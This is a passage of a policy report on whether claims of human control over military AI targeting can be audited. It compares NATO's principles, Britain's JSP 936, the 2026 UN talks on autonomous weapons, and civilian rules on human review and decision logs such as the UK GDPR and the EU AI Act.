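The founding text also limits whom the board can bind. Within the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own staff, commands and agencies, project leaders must periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and these bodies must comply with the standard "once issued". This matters because NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. But project leaders are assessing themselves, and the text does not require them to publish the results.

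Member states can choose whether to use the board's toolkits. The founding text gives the board no power to examine a member's system, demand its records or investigate a strike, and it sets no penalty for falling short. The board's instructions do include avoiding "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". The board therefore lacks the published criterion, access to evidence and penalties it would need to audit national claims of human involvement.

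In August 2025, NATO (2025) described a data quality framework that might help an auditor indirectly. It includes measurable indicators for properties such as accuracy and timeliness, and guidance on tracking where data came from. A record of the data's age and origin would help an inspector investigate a mistake like the school strike in Iran, which reportedly resulted from outdated data, but it would not show whether the person approving the strike had noticed how old the data was.

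### One strike, two national rulebooks

NATO owns some surveillance aircraft, but its 32 members own nearly all the weapons. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, found that members differ widely in their investment and interest in new technology, which makes common standards harder to reach. The principles are only a "baseline for Allies" and do not supersede national commitments.

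Two allies can therefore put the same weapon in different categories. A drone that circles an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored list would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because no operator selects its targets. The British Ministry of Defence's rulebook for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, describes an autonomous system as one that can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. It contrasts this with automated systems that "only perform pre-programmed actions", so a British official could reasonably call the drone automated.

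The problem is worse when allies share one decision. Suppose a British analyst checks a target nominated by software and passes it to an American crew, which fires. The analyst assumes the crew will look at the target again, while the crew assumes the analyst has looked closely enough. Each government can truthfully claim that its own person was involved. An inspector would need both countries' records to discover that nobody had studied the image for more than a few seconds.

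JSP 936 requires a responsible officer to be satisfied that AI or related data from another country meets British policy before British forces use it. The rule arguably extends to targets that an ally's software nominates, because the section on allied AI counts AI's outputs as AI. In practice, the officer would have to know how the American software works and how its users check it, and the US government may not want to share either. The duty is weaker when British AI goes to an ally, because the officer "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that the ally will use it in line with British policy.

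### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain's own promise is "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 repeats this several times without defining either phrase, and its glossary only spells out abbreviations. A footnote adds that the involvement must continue throughout the AI's lifecycle. This rules out the loosest interpretation, that an engineer's work during development is enough, but it does not specify how much involvement is required at the moment of attack.

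The Ministry of Defence came closest to a definition a year later, in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The wording is rather tangled, but it ties the need for human intervention to each person's legal obligations and role, and treats the human as "the accountable actor". A software tester, a commander and a drone operator would therefore have different duties. This is a sensible start, because an inspector could list the legal duties of each role and look for evidence that the person carried them out. But many of those duties also depend on judgement. IHL requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and two inspectors could easily disagree about what was feasible in 67 seconds.

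In December 2023, before either document existed, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It found that ministers had not lived up to their slogan of being "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee was surprised that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon and urged the government to adopt one. It also called for human control at every stage of such a weapon's life and for Parliament to have enough information to scrutinise policy.

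In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, published in February 2024, ministers declined to adopt a definition but repeated that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Without a definition, nobody can check whether Britain has such a weapon, and the radar-hunting drone shows how much the answer could depend on the definition chosen. The government also promised to work with allies so that any illegal, unsafe or unethical use of military AI is "identified, attributed and held to account", which would be difficult without agreed terms and good records.

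A decent argument for the government's position is that the amount of control people have over a system matters whatever its category, and that a government that spends years perfecting the categories may neglect the control. JSP 936 follows this logic and does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. That approach can work only if officials write down, for each system, what the humans are supposed to do.

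### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 requires somebody to set out, for every agreed context of use, where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, officials must review the arrangements. An honest and detailed statement would give an inspector the criterion that Bessent's promise after Shenzhen lacked. But JSP 936 does not specify how detailed the statement must be, so "a trained operator approves each engagement" might pass.

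JSP 936 also has a wider scope than the Pentagon's directive, expressly covering decision-support tools, command-and-control software and programs that recognise objects in surveillance imagery. It uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended practice.

| Duty | Force | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation | Must | The officer's name and delegated powers |
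| Set out where humans are involved and who is accountable | Must | The statement for the context in question |
| Analyse how humans and AI divide the work | Must | The analysis for each mode of operation |
| Label documents and images that AI helped produce | Must | The label on a target file |
| Take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds | Must | The order to withdraw it and the later review |
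| Identify alternative sources when AI advises an operator | Should | The list of sources |
| Have an expert make extra checks on AI output behind risky decisions | Should | The expert's findings |
| Produce and keep documentation | Should | The project's files |
| Set up independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects | Should | The assurer's reports and reporting line |

The firm duties mostly concern organisation and design. The provisions on alternative sources and expert checks come closest to an individual targeting decision, but they are only recommendations. If the hypothetical army with 240 nominations in a shift were British, JSP 936 would cover its software, and the ministry would need a statement describing the reviewing officer's role. JSP 936 would recommend, but not require, that a colleague check the software's riskier output. No clause would require the unit to record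 what the officer saw before approving a particular target.

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating. The Second Permanent Secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or occasionally ministers, approve projects rated "critical" or "severe". Projects with lower ratings go to a defence-wide committee or stay within the organisation. If the ethical risk is high enough, officials must also refer AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", such as missile strikes, to the ministry's AI policy unit.

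The rating reflects residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a targeting tool mislabels one vehicle in twenty, and the project team counts on a human reviewer to catch the errors. The team could then give the tool a modest rating and avoid the most senior approval. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the rating is too low, and the people best placed to challenge it may never have seen the project. JSP 936 requires tests of the AI and involves users in testing the system, but it sets no minimum for how many of the machine's errors those users must catch.

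### The first year of British assurance

JSP 936 requires the board of each major defence organisation to send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance every year, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". This is its strongest audit provision, because the evidence goes to a senior official who could presumably demand changes. But the organisations make the claims about themselves, and JSP 936 does not require them to publish the statements.

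*Laying the Groundwork* summarises the first round. By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed responsible officers, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Ministry of Defence described its work on responsible AI as at "a formative stage", and every organisation cited a shortage of qualified people in its statement. The report does not reproduce the statements, count the systems they cover or list any that failed. It also says that the responsible officers do not test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. An inspector checking whether a particular targeting tool gave its users enough time to think would have to ask someone lower in the organisation.

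JSP 936's framework for rating ethical risk is in its second part, which is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page for AI ethics cards that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create. The published first part describes itself as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

The ministry's own advisers have identified what is missing. Its ethics panel, which includes academics, an arms executive and a campaigner, discussed a new version of the policy in December 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members wanted more emphasis on "ways for the human to disagree with the machine". Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told them that false information from decision-support software does harm only when a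 person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Participants then suggested that future doctrine look at how to track both the many small actions that AI informs and how people had checked them. Such tracking would be a large step towards decision records. However, the panel only advises, and before the December meeting it had not met for ten months.

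Pressure to move faster has grown since. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, observed in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. The same month, the campaign group Action on Armed Violence criticised secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards (Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*). In November its director wrote about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm (Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*). An inspector auditing human involvement would most want to examine strikes that killed civilians, but she cannot identify them if nobody has recorded the deaths.

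### The Political Declaration

Britain has also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty states have joined, but the declaration is not legally binding. It closely follows the Pentagon's principles. Under the declaration, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. They should also train the people who use or approve it to understand its limits and guard against automation bias.

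As in the Pentagon's directive, the auditors are insiders and they audit the technology. Endorsers promise the public only that they will announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. The declaration sets no deadline or format for this information and appoints nobody to read it. *Laying the Groundwork* would probably meet the requirement, but a press release with a paragraph on training might also meet it.

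## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for about twelve years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Unlike the Political Declaration, the CCW can produce binding law. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree even to start negotiating a treaty. Their drafts are still useful because they break human control into separate measures, some of which are fairly easy to check.

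### Decision by consensus

The CCW dates from 1980. Each of its protocols bans or restricts a type of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. It has 128 parties (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters), which decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

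The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) does the drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes its 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

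In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which the campaign group Article 36 (2019) discussed in a policy note. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Like NATO's principle on responsibility, this establishes who is accountable for an attack but not whether anyone examined it beforehand.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

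The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, contains the wording the group had provisionally agreed on. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand. The drone that dives on any radar matching a stored list would therefore be an autonomous weapon under this definition, even if a British official called it automated.

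Decision-support software falls outside the description as long as a person has to act on each nomination, so the CCW texts would not help the officer reviewing 240 nominations in a shift. But if the army connected the software's output directly to its missile launchers, the two together would probably count as one autonomous weapon.

In September 2026 the chair, in den Bosch, explained for the record how he understood the revised description. He said in the United Nations transcript of September 4 that the words "is capable of" govern all of it, and that the purpose for which engineers designed a system does not matter. This differs from the Pentagon's directive, in which the semi-autonomous category depends on how users intend a weapon to work. On the chair's reading, a drone that can choose its own targets would seem to count even when an operator chooses them. Inspectors could then settle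 the category by testing the drone, without reconstructing anyone's intentions, but they would still not know whether a person had chosen the target of a particular strike.

### Five measures for human control

The December text says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. It gives a non-exhaustive list of five measures through which states "should" ensure this judgement and control. The table assumes an outside inspector who can see the armed force's files.

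| Measure | Evidence to ask for | What the inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A. A responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Orders naming the commander; a dated legal assessment | Who was in charge and whether the assessment exists, but hardly whether regard for ethics was "due" |
| B. Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Written limits; flight and firing data; test results | Whether the weapon kept to its limits, but not whether the limits were adequate |
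| C. No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Copies of the settings before and after the mission; software tests | Whether the settings changed and who changed them, with room for argument over "significant" |
| D. Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A live demonstration; the time between a stop command and its effect | Whether the mechanism works, and whether it is timely once somebody sets a time limit |
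| E. A defined perimeter and only "military objects" as targets | Coordinates in the order; the flight track; the list of target types; damage assessments | Whether the weapon stayed inside the perimeter and, less reliably, whether what it hit was military |

Much of this is more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the text contains no numbers, so a state could limit a weapon to 5,000 square kilometres and thirty days, record both limits accurately and pass the factual part of measure B. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, acknowledged on September 1 that the later drafts set no thresholds for area or time either, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript.

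Measure D also has a gap because "and/or" joins its two halves. A munition that destroys itself after forty minutes appears to comply even if nobody can recall it before then.

Measure E's limit on targets would be easier to check if it restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for that wording. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. An inspector could check whether a weapon's target list includes buses, but may be unable to find out who was using a particular bus at a particular minute.

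None of the five measures requires a person to approve individual targets. A commander could study the legal position, order a weapon to hunt tanks inside ten square kilometres for forty minutes, leave it to operate on its own, and still satisfy all five, which may be lawful in an empty desert. A government could therefore comply fully with the December text while members of the public took "human control" to mean something much closer to a person deciding on each strike.

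### Testing, automation bias and investigation

The text also contains duties for the rest of a weapon's life. States should test their weapons, including in realistic simulations of the places where they will operate, and should train commanders and operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do. Legal reviewers should conduct a new review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets. An inspector could ask for the test reports, training records and legal reviews.

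The duty on automation bias is weaker. States should take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". The text has no provision for measuring how often operators accept a wrong identification, so an armed force could comply by adding an hour of training without checking whether it helped.

Under the text, states "must" have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. This provision is probably the most useful to an auditor, since a serious investigation would try to establish who authorised the weapon and what they knew. But the text doesn't require anyone to save the data that investigators would need. The word "internal" also suggests that the report goes up the state's own chain of command.

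### What changed by September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of September 4–5, 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several earlier drafts from that year, including another rolling text in June, a draft report on July 7 and a revised draft on September 3. The deletions that journalists reported may therefore have removed wording that entered a draft only in 2026.

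The comparison below draws on the chair's statements, the ICRC's paper and an account of the adopted report by Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems that "can" identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | The report keeps a definition, based on what a system "is capable of" |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" in the chair's account |
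| Applicable law | "International law, in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | The report has no such reference |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of these terms | The July draft added them and the final report dropped them |
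| Understanding of the weapon | States should ensure that commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limits | States should ensure that people *can* understand its use and effects |
| Military targets only | Part of measure E | The July draft had already dropped the limit |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | The chair cut the clause on September 3 |
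| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | The report no longer refers to either |
| Investigation | Internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and action | The chair trimmed the clause on September 3 |

The two accounts of the applicable law may differ less than they seem. The United States had proposed wording about the law "applicable in armed conflict", and Norway's delegate thought it meant much the same as the draft. Human Rights Watch may have read the final wording more narrowly than the chair did.

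The change about understanding got little attention, but it weakens an auditor's position. According to the United Nations transcript of September 3, In den Bosch explained that the text now uses the phrase "can be understood" because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something. He has a point, but an examiner can test whether operators understand their weapon by quizzing twenty of them. Under the new wording, a readable manual might be enough even if all twenty failed.

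### Checking the reported deletions

The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats forced several safeguards out of the text. They spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, after the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, according to IANS's summary of the story, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Austria's delegate later complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute".

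The phrase "ethical considerations" was removed, as reported. It appears in the December text, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the final report lacks it. The removal makes very little difference to an inspector, because no one had proposed a way to check for ethical considerations.

"Predictable" and "reliable" also disappeared, but the December text never contained them. They were in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which the chair kept on September 3 with some added explanation. In under two days, delegates removed something the group had gained that year and returned roughly to their December position on this point. The loss is still real, because engineers can measure reliability by running a weapon against a thousand decoys and counting its mistakes.

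The claim that negotiators removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack is harder to confirm. The December text has no such requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement made on September 1, lists what the July draft required of humans and does not mention one either. The closest provision is the human assessment of legal obligations in measure A, which covers the effects of a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Israel asked the chair on September 1 to cut that assessment, and two days later he seems to have moved it into its own sub-paragraph. If the *Post* meant this provision, its removal matters, but "review of targets" overstates it, because a lawyer could assess a weapon's likely effects before take-off without seeing any particular target.

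### Traceability and the missing log

On September 2, Spain, Peru and Mexico defended the word "traceable", which sounds like the term an auditor would most want to keep. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, Britain's delegate explained that in technical usage it means being able to reconstruct an AI system's data, development and decision logic, and generally not tracing a weapon back to "an accountable decision maker". Britain did not object to keeping the idea but thought "explainable" would cover it more clearly.

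Britain was probably right about the usage, which matches the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, so keeping the word would have done little to help anyone establish who sent a weapon or what that person had seen.

A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said that other paragraphs already addressed predictability, reliability and explainability in substance, and that traceability was the least represented of the four. She proposed adding to the paragraph on investigations that states should retain records, "such as operational logs", sufficient for them to review how the weapons had functioned.

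A sentence of this kind would have given investigators logs to work with. The state would still have held those logs, and they would have covered the weapon's functioning more than the commander's reasoning. In his next draft, the chair instead cut the investigation paragraph down to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

### Whether "human" should come before "control"

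Delegates spent much of September 1 debating the chair's suggestion to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the new wording, "human" no longer clearly applied to control. Israel supported the change because the older phrase might be read to mean that people must control a weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan a mission or decide to activate the weapon. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with international humanitarian law.

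Pakistan objected to writing only "control" because people set every control the group had discussed, from the search area to the off-switch, and the shorter term would invite the idea that "a machine could control itself". Norway wanted to keep the word "human" in "human control" because people must be able to apply their judgements to the weapon, not merely form them. It would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved that meaning.

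The dispute over the surrounding paragraphs was more important. Under the chair's draft, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that an attack would comply with IHL. Pakistan warned that a state could fulfil its duty by making this determination in good faith before launch, even if it could do little or nothing to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgements into effect, including when circumstances change. Ireland made a similar proposal, and Singapore replied that an air-defence system has only seconds to respond, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway said its own wording did not require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon when the law calls for one.

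Norway's version is better for an auditor because an inspector can test a capacity by having an operator send a stop command to a weapon in mid-flight and timing the response, whereas a determination leaves at most a signed form. For air defence, the only workable capacity may be the ability to switch off the whole system.

The delegates also disagreed about whether the list of measures was binding. Israel and Canada saw it as a set of tools to use where they fit. The ICRC called the measures a minimum that would become "meaningless" if states treated them as optional. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helped the diplomats, but an inspector who found a weapon with no way to deactivate it would not know whether to report a breach.

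### The November mandate

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

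The talks required consensus, so these majorities could not decide the matter. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028.

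On the last night of the talks, the supporters conceded one term after another. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

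The parties agreed on November 21 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open what it will contain and whether it will be binding. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. The Americans had helped weaken the text during the week, but he reports only Russian objections from the final hours.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

Supporters of a treaty think autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law does not settle clearly enough. Austria warned that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation, which could undermine international law. The ICRC also wants new prohibitions, above all on autonomous weapons that target people. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

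The United States prefers guidelines and maintains that IHL already governs these weapons. Le Poidevin reported that India, Russia and Turkey support that position. On September 3, the American delegate added that states belong to different treaties, so a common text has to distinguish accurately between what is already law and what is only good practice. This concern is reasonable because carelessly restating a rule can weaken it.

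Russia also told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. Under that approach, each government would write the criterion for its own audit. The criterion could still be useful if the government published it, but Russia did not offer to do so.

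Turkey made the most specific reservation about disclosure. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", or affect legitimate research and industry. It also denied that the references to control and human judgement create a new legal standard, noting that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Turkey has an arms industry to protect, including the maker of the Kargu-2. But much of the evidence about human involvement, such as a commander's order, a flight track or the time of a stop command, is not source code and would reveal little about how the software works.

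### No duty to show anyone the evidence

Whether to adopt a binding treaty is partly separate from whether anyone could check compliance. Voluntary guidelines could include a standard form for recording who authorised a weapon and within what limits, and a binding treaty could omit it. In its August paper, the ICRC proposed adding to the draft a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither concerns record-keeping or inspection.

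The December text does not require states to keep a decision record, report their use of autonomous weapons to each other or admit inspectors. It encourages them to exchange practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Suppose one country's weapon destroys a bus across the border, and its government insists that the weapon was under human control. The government would have to investigate a possible violation internally, but it would not have to tell the neighbouring country what it found or show that anyone had set limits on the weapon before launch.

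The CCW's parties have agreed to keep records of weapons use before. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires states bound by it to record, as far as practicable, the explosive munitions they use, so that people can find and clear the ones that fail to explode. These records help to show where the munitions landed, but the protocol does not require states to record who chose the target.

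## Civilian rules on human review, record-keeping and audit

Banks use software to judge loan applications, employers use it to rank job candidates, and police forces use it to match faces. Often the software recommends and a person approves, much as in a targeting cell. Some civilian rules define the person's role more precisely than any of the military texts, and some require records or outside auditors. Few of these rules apply to armed forces, but several have been in use long enough to show how organisations respond to them.

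### Data protection law and the token human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, has special rules for important decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". A company could try to avoid those rules by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software proposes. European guidance tries to prevent this. When people request a review of an automated decision, it requires the reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted this passage and considered the conditions for human oversight before a decision to be similar.

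Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the idea into law by defining a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, in which software evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to make the test much clearer, or to classify even a cursory review as meaningful.

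The same section of the Act contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An analyst with a "reject" button has that opportunity even if they never press it. The test resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon to "allow" people to exercise judgement.

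The stricter test has applied in full to police forces since February 5, 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Police may skip some safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Reconsidering afterwards may be tolerable for a watch-list entry, which someone can delete, but it would be useless after a missile strike.

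The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 fills in most of what the Act leaves open. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The table applies them to the hypothetical officer who reviews 240 nominations in a shift, and combines the two criteria on influence and authority in one row.

| ICO criterion | Evidence an inspector could ask for | What would remain uncertain |
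|---|---|---|
| The reviewer assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | The times of each approval and each launch | Very little about timing, but a good deal about the quality of the assessment |
| The reviewer can influence the outcome and has authority to change it | Written orders; earlier rejections and what happened next | Whether the officer felt free to refuse |
| The reviewer understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Training records and test results | Whether a tired officer applied the training |
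| The reviewer takes account of the data behind the decision | A log of what the screen showed and which files the officer opened | Whether the officer thought about them |

People must apply these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or merely entering its data does not count either. By that standard, an engineer's work on targeting code would not count as human involvement in a strike.

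In one of the ICO's examples, a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others. A human has made the decision, and the machine only applies a simple rule. A defence ministry might argue the same about a drone that attacks any radar on a stored list. It could hardly do so for software that ranks vehicles by how suspiciously they move, which is closer to another ICO example, a lettings platform that scores would-be tenants on their payment history and behaviour.

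The ICO also says organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved". It doesn't specify a format, so a ticked box might be enough. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code that courts must take into account is due to follow, but the independent panel that reviews it may not consider national security matters. British law also allows exemptions from many data protection duties where defence requires it.

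### How organisations claim a human

The ICO's impact assessment for the draft suggests that many organisations prefer not to call their decisions automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many classify their systems as "decision support" instead. Among businesses that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

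Businesses reported these figures about themselves, and the ICO's own enquiries were less encouraging. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about their recruitment software (A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*) and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions (Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). The two samples differ, so one does not refute the other. But an employer who says in good faith that "a human checks" may mean a recruiter who reads only the applications the software ranked highly.

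In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Such reviewers' decisions might legally count as solely automated. Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, a point that the Pentagon's directive and Britain's JSP 936 do not address directly.

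Courts have sometimes examined whether the human review a company claimed was meaningful. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had barred from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges did not accept that this review was much more than symbolic. That December, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, the maker of software that "only recommends" cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions merely because someone else signs the final decision.

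### The EU AI Act's logs and double checks

The EU AI Act is more demanding about records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of them, it leaves open which human actions the log must capture. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software might pick a face out of a crowd. Those logs must contain at least:

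- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The fourth item exists because the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, prohibits anyone from acting on such a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Together, the two articles come closer to requiring a decision record than anything in the military texts. An inspector would have the image, the database and two names, but would not necessarily know how long either person looked, or whether the second saw the first one's answer before giving their own.

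The Act's preamble gives little detail on what makes two checks separate. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. They would arguably comply even if they both confirmed the match at the same terminal, three seconds apart.

The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border forces are presumably among the main users of this technology, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant for.

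The rest of Article 14 is mostly about design. People must be able to oversee the system effectively, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Designers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone would press it in time requires testing people on realistic cases that include some machine errors.

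Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from all of these rules. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same image-recognition product to border guards and an army must still build the civilian version to the Act's standard. The army might then get the logging features too, but the Act wouldn't require it to switch them on.

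There is also no enforcement record to learn from yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, nobody will know whether the second person under the two-person rule forms an independent opinion or just approves the first person's.

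### The car that records who was driving

Car regulators have had more success with a narrower question. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on suitable roads. According to MarkLines' copy of the regulation, the system drives the car in place of the driver while it is on, but the driver can override it at any time. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car.

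The regulation requires each car to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the lane keeping system switched on, when it issued a transition demand, and when it switched off and why (for example, because the driver turned the wheel). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, compares such a device to an aircraft's black box. The device stores time-stamped flags for important events, so the file stays small and anyone can read the sequence.

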